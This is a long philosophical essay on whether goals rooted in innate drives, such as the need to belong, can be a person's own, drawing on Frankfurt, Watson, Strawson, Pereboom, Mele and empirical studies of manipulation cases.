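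In all of these theories, people's goals still depend on drives. If she works to satisfy an innate need for competence, her ambition still expresses an innate drive. The theories conflict only with the part of the projection claim that ranks the need to belong above other needs. They also conflict with each other, but we can't tell from her career alone which is right, because a good theorem would bring her both status and a sense of competence.

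### Latches and felt-tip pens

Experiments with animals and small children can get closer to an interest in the work itself, because their tasks can be much less social than a career. Before his experiments with infant monkeys that clung to cloth mothers, Harry Harlow studied whether monkeys would learn without the usual rewards. For *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive* (1950), he, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer put a mechanical puzzle in the cages of four rhesus monkeys for twelve days. To open it, a monkey had to undo fastenings such as a pin and a hook in the right order, and there was nothing inside. The monkeys worked at it anyway and became good at opening it, better than four others that had been given only the dismantled puzzle. When the researchers then added food, it tended to disrupt the monkeys' performance.

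The monkeys couldn't get acceptance or admiration from a latch, so they had some motive that wasn't social. The researchers called it a manipulation drive, and it seems close to curiosity. The experiment used only eight monkeys, and it doesn't rule out that monkeys learn to enjoy handling things when they are young. But it makes an innate interest in problems plausible, and if monkeys have one, people probably do too.

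Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) studied a similar interest in 51 children aged three to five who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised one group a "Good Player" certificate for drawing pictures. Two other groups also drew pictures, but one got the certificate as a surprise and the other got nothing. One or two weeks later, teachers put the pens out in the classroom and observers recorded what the children chose to do. Those who had been promised the certificate spent 8.6 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 18.1 per cent for those who had received it as a surprise and 16.7 per cent for those who had received nothing.

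The certificate was a form of recognition, so if the children had been drawing to win approval, the promise of one should have suited them. Instead, it seems to have made drawing, which they had liked, feel like a job. The children can't have lost interest just because no more certificates were on offer, since the third group had never had any and drew for about twice as long.

In 1999, Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner pooled 128 experiments and found that expected rewards such as prizes and money tended to reduce people's later interest in a task, while praise tended to increase it, at least among college students. Someone who thinks achievement is about acceptance can point out that praise is a better sign of acceptance than a prize. Deci and Ryan think praise works by showing people they are competent. If they are right, a good score on an anonymous test should have much the same effect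 as a compliment.

### Fitting in and standing out

A more basic objection to the acceptance theory is that it seems to fit whatever people do. Marilynn Brewer proposed that people need both to belong to a group and to be different from its other members. Leary and Gabriel think one motive explains both, since people conform to be accepted and stand out so that the group will find them uniquely valuable. People show off their abilities to win acceptance, and sometimes play dumb for the same reason. Baumeister and Leary suggest that even violence may fit. Gang members may attack someone to prove their loyalty, and a person may need secure relationships before he can risk making enemies.

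In 2006 Grigori Perelman declined the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, which he had won for work that led to a proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Four years later he turned down a million dollars for the proof. One could say that he wanted recognition if he had accepted the medal, but one could also say that he refused it to gain recognition, since he became more famous than most people who accept it. If the theory that ambition is a search for acceptance explains either decision equally well, it gives no reason to think that he refused the medal for the sake of acceptance.

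A single mechanism can have opposite effects and still make definite predictions. A thermostat turns the heating on in one room and off in another, but we would know it was broken if it heated a room that was already too hot. Similarly, if people both conform and stand out in order to be accepted, they should try harder to stand out when they feel replaceable and to conform when they feel odd. They should also hide their cleverness from people who would be put off by it, but not from people who admire it. DeWall and his colleagues tested predictions of this sort, and their results could have contradicted those predictions.

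The same approach would work for the mathematician. Suppose the colleagues whose company she most wants lose interest in prime numbers and take up a geometry problem that she could work on just as well. If she wants their acceptance and not the theorem, she should switch. If she keeps working on primes, the theory is wrong about her, unless someone can name another group she wants to impress and predict what she will do when that group loses interest too.

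The mathematician may also want to be accepted because it would help her prove the theorem. Leary and Gabriel grant that not every attempt to belong comes from the need to belong, and give the example of a businessperson who joins an association only to increase sales. Similarly, the mathematician might go to a conference dinner she would rather skip, and be charming all evening, because another guest knows how to prove the step she is missing.

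## The addict who rejects his craving: having a desire and endorsing it

Even if the mathematician's ambition grew from a wish for approval that she never chose, it may still be her own if she endorses it. In a 1971 essay (reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained the difference between having a desire and endorsing it by describing three drug addicts.

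All three addicts have the same physical condition, and none of them can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to stop, but the craving is always too strong. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade, he would try to bring it back. The third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may plan cleverly to get the drug and may also want to leave it alone, but he doesn't care which desire he ends up acting on.

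To explain how they differ, Frankfurt distinguished two levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take the drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, without wanting it to move him to take the drug. Someone who does want a particular desire to move him to act has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. The unwilling addict has a second-order volition in favour of abstaining, the willing addict has one in favour of his craving, and the wanton has none. Frankfurt thought that animals and small children are wantons, and that adults sometimes act like them.

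The unwilling addict's craving is his in the sense that he feels it. But he has sided against it, so Frankfurt thought he could truthfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The willing addict can't get rid of his craving either, and Frankfurt concluded that his will isn't free, because he would take the drug whether or not he wanted the craving to win. But because he does want it to win, he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it. He has made the craving his own by endorsing it, even if he never chose to have it.

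Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, later applied this idea to a person's whole character. He thought that people become responsible for their characters by identifying with some of their dispositions now, whether or not they caused those dispositions. He disagreed with Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for their characters to the extent that their own voluntary actions helped to produce them. Frankfurt's view is compatible with premise 4, that nobody chooses his innate drives.

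### Two people who want to be liked

A nurse loves it when her patients thank her, and she goes home feeling flat on days when nobody does. She has thought about this desire and is glad to have it, because it makes her notice what her patients need. She would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to thanks.

An accountant wants his colleagues to like him. When they make fun of a trainee's stammer at lunch, he laughs along. He is ashamed of this and resolves every morning not to laugh, but he still does it every lunchtime.

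If the wish for approval is innate, neither the nurse nor the accountant chose it. But on Frankfurt's account, the nurse's wish is her own, while the accountant acts on a desire he has rejected. Unlike Miessler's puppets, the nurse has examined the desire that moves her and is content with it.

On this account, therefore, goals that come from the need to belong may or may not be a person's own. Two people can have the same desire, with the same origin and strength, and it can be a goal for only one of them. Frankfurt separates having a goal from being moved by a desire. In his example, a father who loves his son suddenly feels an urge to kill him. The urge is real, but Frankfurt denies that it gives the father even a weak reason to act on it. A desire instead gives a person "a problem", namely whether to accept it or try to get rid of it.

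The trainee may not care whether the accountant endorses his wish to be liked. Frankfurt holds that someone who renounces a desire and struggles conscientiously against it is no longer responsible for its persistence, or for what it makes him do. That seems too generous if the accountant could eat somewhere else. Frankfurt could reply that the accountant isn't struggling conscientiously if he keeps coming back to the same table. But then feeling ashamed in private isn't enough to disown a desire, and we also need to know what the accountant has done to resist it.

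### Why should the higher desire win?

The accountant's wish not to laugh for approval is itself a desire. Watson (1975) asked in *Free Agency* why such a desire should represent the accountant's own view more than his other desires do. If two desires conflict, a desire about one of them may just be one more desire in the conflict. The accountant could even be a wanton about his second-order desires, having them without caring which of them prevails.

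Suppose he also wishes he could stop being ashamed, because the shame spoils his evenings. He now has a first-order desire for approval, a second-order desire not to be moved by that desire, and a third-order desire to be rid of the second. If a desire becomes his own only when he endorses it through a higher-order desire, the third requires a fourth, the fourth requires a fifth, and so on without end. But if the second-order desire can be his own without endorsement, it is unclear why the first-order desire can't be.

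Frankfurt had anticipated this regress in the 1971 essay. He said that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question about them. Watson replied that this was arbitrary, because it seemed to mean only that the person refuses to go on asking.

Watson instead distinguished wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, but he sees nothing good about doing so. A person's values are roughly the aims and principles that he would say make for a good life when he is calm and honest. They have authority because he can reject some of them only by relying on others. If he gave them all up, he would have no point of view from which to judge anything.

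Values also don't require a higher level of desire. Watson thought that people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to act on. This seems true of the young surgeon. When she turned down the pharmacy, she was probably comparing the two kinds of work without asking herself whether she endorsed her desire to operate.

This distinction also applies to desires that come from upbringing, which a person can reject just as she can reject a craving. In one of Watson's examples, someone feels guilty at the thought of moving away from her family, although she sees no good reason to stay. If her guilt comes only from how her family raised her and she doesn't agree with it, she doesn't value staying, even though guilt can look like a moral judgement.

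### Checking a sum

Frankfurt answered Watson in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) explains that Frankfurt compared making up one's mind to checking a sum. Suppose a shopkeeper adds 17, 26 and 38 twice and gets 81 both times. He could keep checking for the rest of his life, but it isn't arbitrary to stop if the results agree and he has no reason to expect a different one. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he doesn't have to be certain that he will never revise the answer, only to decide that more checking isn't warranted.

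A person can stop examining her desires when she finds no conflict among them and expects to find none. Frankfurt called such a person wholehearted. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he added that she doesn't need a further desire to approve of the ones she has. She needs only to be satisfied with them. He defined satisfaction as the "absence of any tendency or inclination to alter" her condition. Satisfaction stops the regress because it isn't another desire that would itself need approval.

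The comparison with arithmetic has a weakness. If the shopkeeper had misread 38 as 33, he would have got 76 every time he checked, because each check started from the same mistake. Similarly, a person could examine her desires many times and find no conflict, because all her standards came from one narrow upbringing.

Frankfurt can reply that the question of what a person should care about, unlike the shopkeeper's sum, has no correct answer independent of what anyone thinks. He thinks things are important to people only because of what they already care about. If so, a lack of conflict is enough to settle which desire she endorses, which is all Watson had asked for. This is a good answer to the regress, but it doesn't tell us whether it matters how she reached her settled view.

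It also has an odd result in the accountant's case. Suppose that after twenty years of lunches he stops being ashamed because he is tired of fighting himself, not because he has decided that laughing at people is fine. He meets Frankfurt's requirement that satisfaction come from a person's awareness of his own condition, since he knows exactly what he is like. In the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt even says that people can accept their desires in "weary resignation". So the accountant seems to have come to own the desire by giving up his resistance to it. Peeters makes a related objection, arguing that satisfaction conflicts with Frankfurt's own view that being a person is something active.

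The philosopher David Velleman worried about people who are too eager to be free of inner conflict. He argued that Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father, was ill because he disowned his hatred, which is roughly what Frankfurt recommends to people with conflicting feelings. Frankfurt replied that the Rat Man had repressed his hatred, whereas someone can reject a feeling while being fully aware of it. The accountant, for instance, is well aware that he wants to be liked. Frankfurt's reply is fair, but Velleman's example still counts against treating a rejected desire as if it belonged to someone else. If the accountant wants to change, he may do better to admit that he badly wants these people to like him, and then spend his time with others.

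### Reading in bed and walking alone

In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson also objected that Frankfurt's account doesn't address where second-order desires come from. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions people from birth to be content with their place in society, so they might well have exactly the desires they want to have. Watson admitted in a footnote that this objection applies equally to his own account, since conditioning can produce values too.

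Ordinary upbringing is much gentler, but Steven Byrnes thinks it has a similar effect. He argues that people disproportionately endorse desires that those they like and admire would approve of. One of his examples is a man who likes both reading in bed and going for walks alone. If his friends admire solitary walks and find reading embarrassing, he will probably treat the wish to walk as his own and the wish to read as an intrusion. After an evening in bed, he might complain that he skipped his walk because he is addicted to a silly book. If his friends instead admire reading and think walking alone is sad, he will have the same two desires but endorse the wish to read, and he might complain that restlessness kept him from his book.

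Byrnes's proposed mechanism depends on Approval Reward and works roughly as follows:

1. Some thoughts are about oneself as seen from outside. Feeling a pain in one's knee is not such a thought, but picturing oneself as a person with an injured knee is.
2. People associate these pictures of themselves with how they look to others. A picture therefore tends to feel good if it shows something that their friends and idols admire, and bad if it shows something they look down on.
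3. People treat a desire as their own when picturing themselves acting on it feels good. When the picture feels bad, they experience the desire as an urge that gets in their way.

According to Byrnes, the same feelings affect what people want to want, what they use willpower to do, and how they would change themselves through drugs or therapy. If he is right, the wish for approval produces some of a person's desires and also affects how she judges them.

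He used to explain this as wishful thinking, in which people want to have admirable traits and so find reasons to believe they do. He now thinks the effect is more direct, because an admired desire feels better when a person pictures herself having it. He also allows that such pictures can feel good or bad for reasons that have nothing to do with other people. The nurse might endorse her wish for thanks partly because other nurses admire it and partly because it makes her better at her job.

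Researchers could test this account by following people who move to a community with different ideals, and asking them how much they want to do various things and which of these desires they endorse. If Byrnes is right, their endorsements should shift towards what their new friends admire, even where the desires stay equally strong. The researchers would have to establish in advance whom each person admires, because Byrnes thinks that people who rebel against prevailing norms usually get their norms from somewhere else, such as a film character, and that being one's authentic self can be an admired ideal.

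Byrnes's account makes endorsement less independent than it seemed, but it does not show that endorsement is just the need to belong, as a defender of the projection claim might argue. Byrnes treats Approval Reward and loneliness as separate mechanisms, and says only that approval has a disproportionate influence. If the man in the example moved to a town of keen readers, the desire he calls his own might change from walking to reading, although he enjoyed both as much as before. Frankfurt would accept that the man's own desires had changed. Someone who thinks that endorsement reveals a person's deepest self should find this harder to accept.

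### The fox and the grapes

Circumstances can also shape what people endorse. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because he can't have them, yet if all that matters is whether he gets what he wants, keeping them from him does him no harm. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that changes, without the person noticing why, to fit what is available.

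Imagine the young surgeon had grown up in a town where no hospital would train a woman. After her application came back unopened, she began to notice how tired surgeons look, and by thirty she says she never really wanted to be one. She runs the pharmacy, likes it, and feels no conflict. On Frankfurt's account, running the pharmacy is wholeheartedly her goal, but on Elster's it matters that she started to look down on surgery only after the hospital refused her.

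Elster didn't object when a person deliberately makes the best of her situation and teaches herself to enjoy what she can have. He called this character planning and thought it tends to make the available options look better, while adaptive preferences make the unavailable ones look worse. An adaptive preference may also reverse when the obstacle disappears. If the hospital changes its rules and the pharmacist starts reading the application form, she probably had not permanently stopped wanting to be a surgeon.

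People can adapt to a lack of company too. After repeated rejection, someone may conclude that she doesn't need friends. This may have happened to some of the people in Carvallo and Gabriel's experiment who claimed to be comfortable without close relationships. But a preference isn't adaptive just because it fits a person's circumstances. The hermit Christopher Knight may have gone to live in the woods because he already preferred to be alone.

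### Finding out where a desire came from

The philosopher John Christman agreed that Frankfurt had left out something important about how people come to have their desires, but he didn't require people to be the source of them. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he asked whether a person resisted the way a desire developed, or would have if she had paid attention to it. She must be able to reflect on this without interference or self-deception, and she must be at least minimally rational. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire itself after reflecting on how she came to have it.

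These two tests can give different answers. Suppose a man loves swimming because his father used to throw him into a freezing lake. He would have resisted this if he could, and he still thinks it was cruel. But remembering it doesn't make his love of swimming feel any less his own. The later test gives the better answer here, because he can condemn what his father did without rejecting the desire that resulted.

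Suppose the pharmacist finds her old diaries. She reads many pages about operations, then the entry about the unopened application, and then, from a week later, her first remark about how dull surgeons are. Her preference fails Christman's test if she is furious and can no longer believe that she chose the pharmacy freely, but it may pass if she thinks she was lucky. The man who likes walking could also learn that he endorses his walks partly because his friends admire them. If this doesn't bother him and he still wants to walk, Byrnes's explanation is no reason to deny that the wish is his own.

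But the history that shaped the desire also shaped the person who judges it. The pharmacist might read her diaries and conclude that the hospital was right, because surgery is no work for a woman. She would then pass the test, unless her upbringing left her unable to reflect on the matter, and some people will think the test has missed what was wrong.

Relational theories of autonomy, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together in a 2000 collection, start from the fact that people need others' help to learn to run their own lives. A parent's question may first lead a child to ask herself whether she really wants something. The influence of people she admires can therefore make her better at judging her desires. Diana Meyers described autonomy as a set of skills that an upbringing can develop or stunt. Andrea Westlund asked whether a person is prepared to answer for her commitments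 when others question them. On Westlund's view, it would matter whether the pharmacist could discuss a friend's objection seriously or would only repeat what her town had taught her.

These theories agree with Christman that a desire can be a person's own even if other people helped to form it. But some relational theorists think autonomy depends on more than what a person would accept. Marina Oshana argued that someone whom others can control isn't autonomous, however sincerely she endorses her life. If the pharmacist's father could close the shop whenever she displeased him, she would lack control over her life even if she loved it. That seems right, but her love of the work could still be her own even if she didn't govern her life.

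The accountant's shame also has a history. Suppose he realises that he got it from his grandmother, whom he adored and who despised flatterers. He laughs to please his colleagues, and he may be ashamed partly because he wants to be someone she would have admired, so the wish for approval is on both sides of his conflict. When he thinks it over, he is still ashamed, because the trainee has started eating lunch alone in the stairwell. This would be a reason not to laugh even if his grandmother had never existed, though without her he might not have noticed it.

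## The man whose goals were planted: manipulation and ultimate origin

Suppose that at forty the accountant finally stops laughing and takes his lunch out to the stairwell, where the trainee eats. He has changed himself. But he did it because he was ashamed, and he never chose to be someone who would feel ashamed. The philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argued that all self-improvement is like this. His Basic Argument goes roughly as follows:

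1. When a person acts for a reason, what he does depends on how he is mentally, including what he wants and values.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what he does, he must be ultimately responsible for how he is, at least in some mental respects.
3. To be responsible for that, he must have consciously chosen to be that way and then brought it about.
4. He could make such a choice only by using preferences, values or ideals that he already had.
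5. To be responsible for the choice, he must therefore be responsible for those earlier preferences, so he must have chosen them too, using still earlier ones.
6. Each choice requires another one before it, so nobody could complete the series, and nobody is ultimately responsible for what he does.

The accountant's series is short. His shame came from adoring his grandmother, and he adored her because he was a small boy and she was kind to him. If he ever chose to adore her, his choice depended on the tastes he had at four, which came from his genes and an upbringing that other people had arranged.

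Chance doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Robert Kane proposed that when someone is torn between duty and desire, the outcome of his effort of will may be partly undetermined, and that he makes himself who he is through such struggles. Strawson asked why a person whose struggle turns out well isn't merely lucky. An inner self that stood apart from the accountant's character and decided which of his desires to follow wouldn't solve the problem either, because its decisions would depend on its own nature, which he didn't choose.

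### What the argument leaves alone

Strawson uses the story of heaven and hell to explain the kind of responsibility he means. If people had this responsibility, it would at least make sense to suppose that God could justly send some of them to eternal torment and others to eternal bliss. He doesn't deny that people can change themselves, though he thinks North Americans tend to exaggerate how much.

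Strawson doesn't deny that people make choices either. In his example, you are about to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note when you see someone outside the shop collecting for Oxfam. What you do next seems entirely up to you, which is why, he argues, people feel ultimately responsible. He thinks this feeling is mistaken, because you didn't create the person who is choosing. But you still weigh the cake against the charity and act on the result, which is what people ordinarily mean by choosing.

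The Basic Argument therefore rules out choosing one's goals only in the sense of being their ultimate source. Like premise 4, it applies to any unchosen starting point. The argument would be just as strong if infants learned the need to belong from the people who hold them, because infants don't choose who holds them.

Many philosophers reply that the demand to create oneself is incoherent, so failing to meet it doesn't matter. Friedrich Nietzsche compared the wish to create oneself to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. According to Strawson, many of them happily admit that nobody has the kind of responsibility that requires self-creation. He answers that this impossible kind is the one most people believe in. He reports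 that in fifteen years his argument convinced almost all his students and only two rejected it.

Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that some common-sense ideas support the demand for self-creation while others contradict it. For example, someone may excuse a thief after hearing about his childhood, but admire a friend for a natural kindness she did nothing to acquire.

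Whether the failure matters depends on what people were relying on. If a judge makes a man suffer because he supposedly made himself wicked, it matters a great deal that nobody can do that. Strawson concludes that punishing people for their actions is ultimately no more just than punishing them for the colour of their hair. But the failure matters little to the young surgeon, who never thought she had created herself before she started school. Even Strawson, in the interview *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, says he can't really live with his conclusion from day to day.

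### Professor Plum

A compatibilist can tell Strawson that he asks too much of people. It is harder to say this to Derk Pereboom, because his argument starts with a man who meets the compatibilists' own conditions. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe his four cases, in all of which Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons:

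1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control at any time. Just before he starts to reason about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He wouldn't have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would later reason and act in this way.
3. Plum grew up in an egoistic society that instilled the same tendencies in him.
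4. Plum lives in an ordinary deterministic world and develops the same tendencies without anyone manipulating him.

In the first case, Plum responds to reasons and his decision fits his higher-order desires, so on Frankfurt's account he acts on a desire of his own. Pereboom still expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible. He then extends this verdict to the other cases by arguing that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters to responsibility, so if Plum isn't responsible in one, he isn't responsible in the next. It would be odd, for instance, if it mattered whether the neuroscientists did their work this morning or forty years ago.

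He then asks why Plum isn't responsible in any of the four cases. He argues that the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision. If he is right, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

Pereboom uses "responsibility" to mean "basic desert", which is deserving praise or blame simply for what one has done, regardless of any good that praise or blame might do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* lists him, Strawson and Schopenhauer among those who have denied that people have it. But Plum still makes a decision in all four cases. To show that people don't choose their goals, the argument would need another premise, that a person has really chosen a goal only if he deserves credit or blame for it. That premise seems false, since a four-year-old can choose a red balloon over a blue one without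 deserving either.

### Could Plum be responsible after all?

Compatibilists who give a "hard-line" reply accept that Plum may be responsible even in the first case. Michael McKenna starts with the fourth, in which Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible there, so she should stay undecided. Pereboom extends his verdict from the first case to the fourth on the grounds that the cases don't differ in any way that matters. If he is right about that, she should be undecided about the other three cases as well.

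The logic is sound, but it leads only to a stalemate, and many people feel surer about the man with the remote-controlled brain than about the ordinary one. McKenna thinks these feelings developed alongside our everyday practices and may be a poor guide to such strange cases. Defenders of the hard line also point to real people whose values changed in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, such as religious converts and new parents. A woman who never cared for babies may find, a week after giving birth, that she would die for her daughter, and people still regard that love as her own even though she didn't choose it.

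Alfred Mele describes a more disturbing change. Chuck used to enjoy torturing animals, though not wholeheartedly, so he freely trained himself to have no reservations, and now he kills people. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth until a team of psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. In the morning she is surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George, but she checks this desire against her values, finds that it fits them perfectly, and kills him that afternoon.

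Frankfurt thinks the origin of a desire doesn't matter, so he would have to judge Sally and Chuck alike, but most people will want to blame only Chuck. Christman's test has the same weakness here as with the pharmacist, because the psychologists also replaced the values Sally would judge by.

The new mother, unlike Sally, usually keeps most of her old values. She can ask whether her love for the baby is making her neglect her older son, and do something about it. This suggests a "soft-line" reply, on which some manipulated people aren't responsible but ordinary people are, because the two differ in some way that matters. As Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, points out, this reply requires a plausible condition for responsibility that Plum fails to meet in some of the cases. Philosophers have proposed several:

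- **Bypassing.** Sally's new values bypassed her ability to control her own mental life. According to *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, this includes the capacity to assess, endorse and sustain one's values.
- **A manipulator.** What matters is how the act is related to another person who brought it about.
- **Missing history.** A responsible person needs the right kind of past, which Sally's new values lack. John Martin Fischer defends a positive requirement of this kind in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021).
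- **Deviant causation.** Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that direct manipulation changes the causal process so much that the victim isn't exercising his own agency at all.

A variation on Sally's case challenges the second proposal. Natalie was as sweet as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm passed over her house and changed her in the same way. Although no one manipulated Natalie, it is hard to see why she would be responsible if Sally isn't. The bypassing view treats them alike, because the storm bypassed Natalie's judgement just as the psychologists bypassed Sally's. The philosopher Xiaofei Liu has argued that such cases instead support the focus on manipulators, but De Marco concludes in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* that they give defenders of bypassing no reason to switch.

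Bypassing seems the best explanation of what went wrong with Sally. It also weakens Pereboom's step from the first case to the second. In the first case, a button suddenly makes a grown man more selfish, overriding the character he already had, but in the second, Plum had no earlier character for the programming to override.

### A designer and a blind process

Mele's zygote case removes the bypassing. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out from the laws of nature and the exact state of the world that a particular zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who will bring the event about. She makes the zygote. The man, Ernie, is healthy, rational and self-controlled, and thirty years later he thinks carefully and does what she planned.

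The argument based on this case has two premises. The first is that Ernie isn't responsible, and the second is that his zygote doesn't differ in any way that matters from any other zygote in a deterministic universe. If both are true, nobody in such a universe is responsible. A defender of bypassing can't object that Diana bypassed Ernie's judgement, since she did all her work before he had any. Many soft-liners therefore take the hard line about Ernie and say that he is responsible.

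Like everyone with an innate drive, Ernie got his starting point before he could object to it. Unlike natural selection, though, Diana has a precise plan, which raises the question of whether the plan affects Ernie's responsibility. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer imagines that an ordinary couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie in the ordinary way, intending him to do what Diana planned thirty years later. Fischer thinks their intention is irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible, and that seems right. If Ernie discovered a letter in which his parents had predicted and hoped for everything he did, he might find it creepy, but it wouldn't show that he had deliberated any less.

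Diana's plan is also much more exact than anything in human genes. She knows what Ernie will do on a certain day, while a need to belong could lead one person to a convent and another to a street gang. But this precision comes from her knowledge. If the universe is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature settle what Ernie does that day whether or not anyone has worked it out. People could have an innate need to belong even if the universe isn't deterministic, so determinism and innate drives are separate threats that need separate evidence.

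Another difference is that Ernie has someone to resent. If Diana planned a murder, she would be badly placed to blame Ernie for it. Patrick Todd used a similar case, in which God designs a world knowing that Ernie will kill a man called Jones. Todd argued that God couldn't blame Ernie because Ernie isn't blameworthy. Critics replied that God's own involvement in the murder could explain this just as well, since a getaway driver is in no position to blame the bank robber even though the robber is guilty.

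If Diana instead stayed to supervise Ernie, adjusting his desires whenever he began to drift from her plan, he could never act on a change of heart. Natural selection can't do this to anyone. If a woman decides to become a hermit, it can't strengthen her need for company in response.

The philosopher Kristin Mickelson argues that if Ernie lacks free will, it is because he didn't create himself, not because he lives in a deterministic universe. A similar doubt arises about Pereboom's explanation. If there were a small chance that a manipulated person would faint just before deciding, nothing would guarantee his decision. Yet if he didn't faint, he still wouldn't seem responsible for it. If Mickelson is right, the zygote case leads back to Strawson's demand for self-creation, and to the reply that nobody could have met it.

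### How people judge planted goals

These arguments begin with the claim that a manipulated person isn't responsible. To test whether people agree, Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, gave each of 480 people one of six versions of a story about a death. In one version, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee to make him desperately want to kill someone. The drug works, and the businessman deliberately knocks over the table and kills a man named Cedric. In another, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather do that than be scalded.

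The researchers combined ratings of responsibility, blame, free will and causation into a score from 1 to 7. Across the six stories, human killers scored 3.52 when someone had manipulated them and 5.74 when an animal or object had set them off. But the pigeon only splashed a man who was already willing to kill and didn't plant that desire in him, so this comparison doesn't show whether the tourist or the drug lowered people's ratings.

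In both versions of a later experiment, the manipulator planned the death, but in one he bypassed the killer's normal thinking and in the other he only changed the killer's surroundings. The killer scored 3.63 in the first version and 5.42 in the second. People seem to excuse someone mainly because his desire was implanted, and much less because somebody else was plotting. This supports the bypassing view, at least as an account of how people judge.

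Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases and, as Murray and Lombrozo report, found that people judged all four differently. He also found that people excused a killer significantly less when the cause was a brain tumour than when it was an intentional manipulator. The tumour is the closest thing in these studies to natural selection, since it changes what someone wants without anyone intending it. But it arises in an adult who already has other desires, unlike an innate drive.

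Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, tested a version of the zygote case on 532 people, after excluding those who failed checks on their attention and understanding. A goddess creates Bill knowing for certain that on his thirtieth birthday he will kill his aunt for her money, and he does. In a second version she is only 95 per cent sure, and in a third Bill's parents conceive him without her help. For each version, other participants read that Bill gave his inheritance to found a homeless shelter instead of killing anyone. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average responsibility scores were:

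| | Goddess certain | Goddess 95 per cent sure | Ordinary conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills his aunt | 1.90 | 2.23 | 2.73 |
| Founds a shelter | 1.66 | 1.87 | 1.82 |

Of those who read about the goddess who was certain, 88 per cent gave Bill a score above the midpoint, so most people didn't share the judgement that the zygote argument depends on. Her involvement made people blame him somewhat less for the murder, but the scores for the two versions in which she created him didn't differ significantly, so determinism probably wasn't the reason. For the shelter, none of the differences was significant.

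Cova's explanation is that people more readily believe that a good act comes from someone's true self than that a bad one does. A designer makes it easier to suppose that the murderer wasn't really being himself. The results only partly fit this explanation. People also thought that the designed founder of the shelter was acting less from his true self than the ordinary founder, but they held him just as responsible.

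In an earlier experiment by Chandra Sripada, a scientist called Dr Z takes an infant from an orphanage and scripts his childhood so that he will grow up to kill a Mrs White. This resembles Pereboom's third case, except that one man, rather than a society, shapes the child. People held the killer less responsible than in a version where Dr Z never carried out his plan. When Sripada added that the killer knew the truth about Mrs White and had his own values, which permitted killing her, a majority said he had acted of his own free will.

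Pereboom and Mele give no independent proof that Plum or Ernie isn't responsible. Their arguments depend on readers sharing that judgment, so it counts against the arguments that so many readers disagree. Still, a majority can be wrong about responsibility, and people may not have grasped what it means for the goddess to be certain.

### A drive that nobody planted

If Byrnes is right about approval, natural selection gave the nurse who loves being thanked by her patients the beginnings of that wish. Strawson would say that she isn't its ultimate source and deserves no ultimate credit for the care it leads her to take. Pereboom would agree that she lacks basic desert. But according to *Precis of Derk Perebooms Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he thinks giving up the free will that basic desert requires wouldn't devastate our sense of agency or of meaning in life, and might even be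 good for us. On his view, she can still have goals and care about them.

On the hard-line view, even a planted wish could be a person's own, so hers clearly is. Others think a manipulator makes the difference, but there is no manipulator in her case. If the history of a wish matters, it counts in her favour that she has had years to think about hers and is glad to have it.

The bypassing view has the most trouble with innate drives, because some of them arrive late. Sexual desire typically arrives at puberty, when a child can already judge what she wants, and it arrives whether or not she approves. If bypassing someone's judgement were always enough to make a desire foreign, most adults would have to regard their sexual desires as foreign. A better version of the view would count a new desire as foreign only if the person is left unable to question it. Puberty mostly leaves people able to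 do so, whereas the psychologists who changed Sally also took away everything she could have used to question her new desire. The need to belong passes this test in most people, since they can notice that they are lonely and still decline an invitation.

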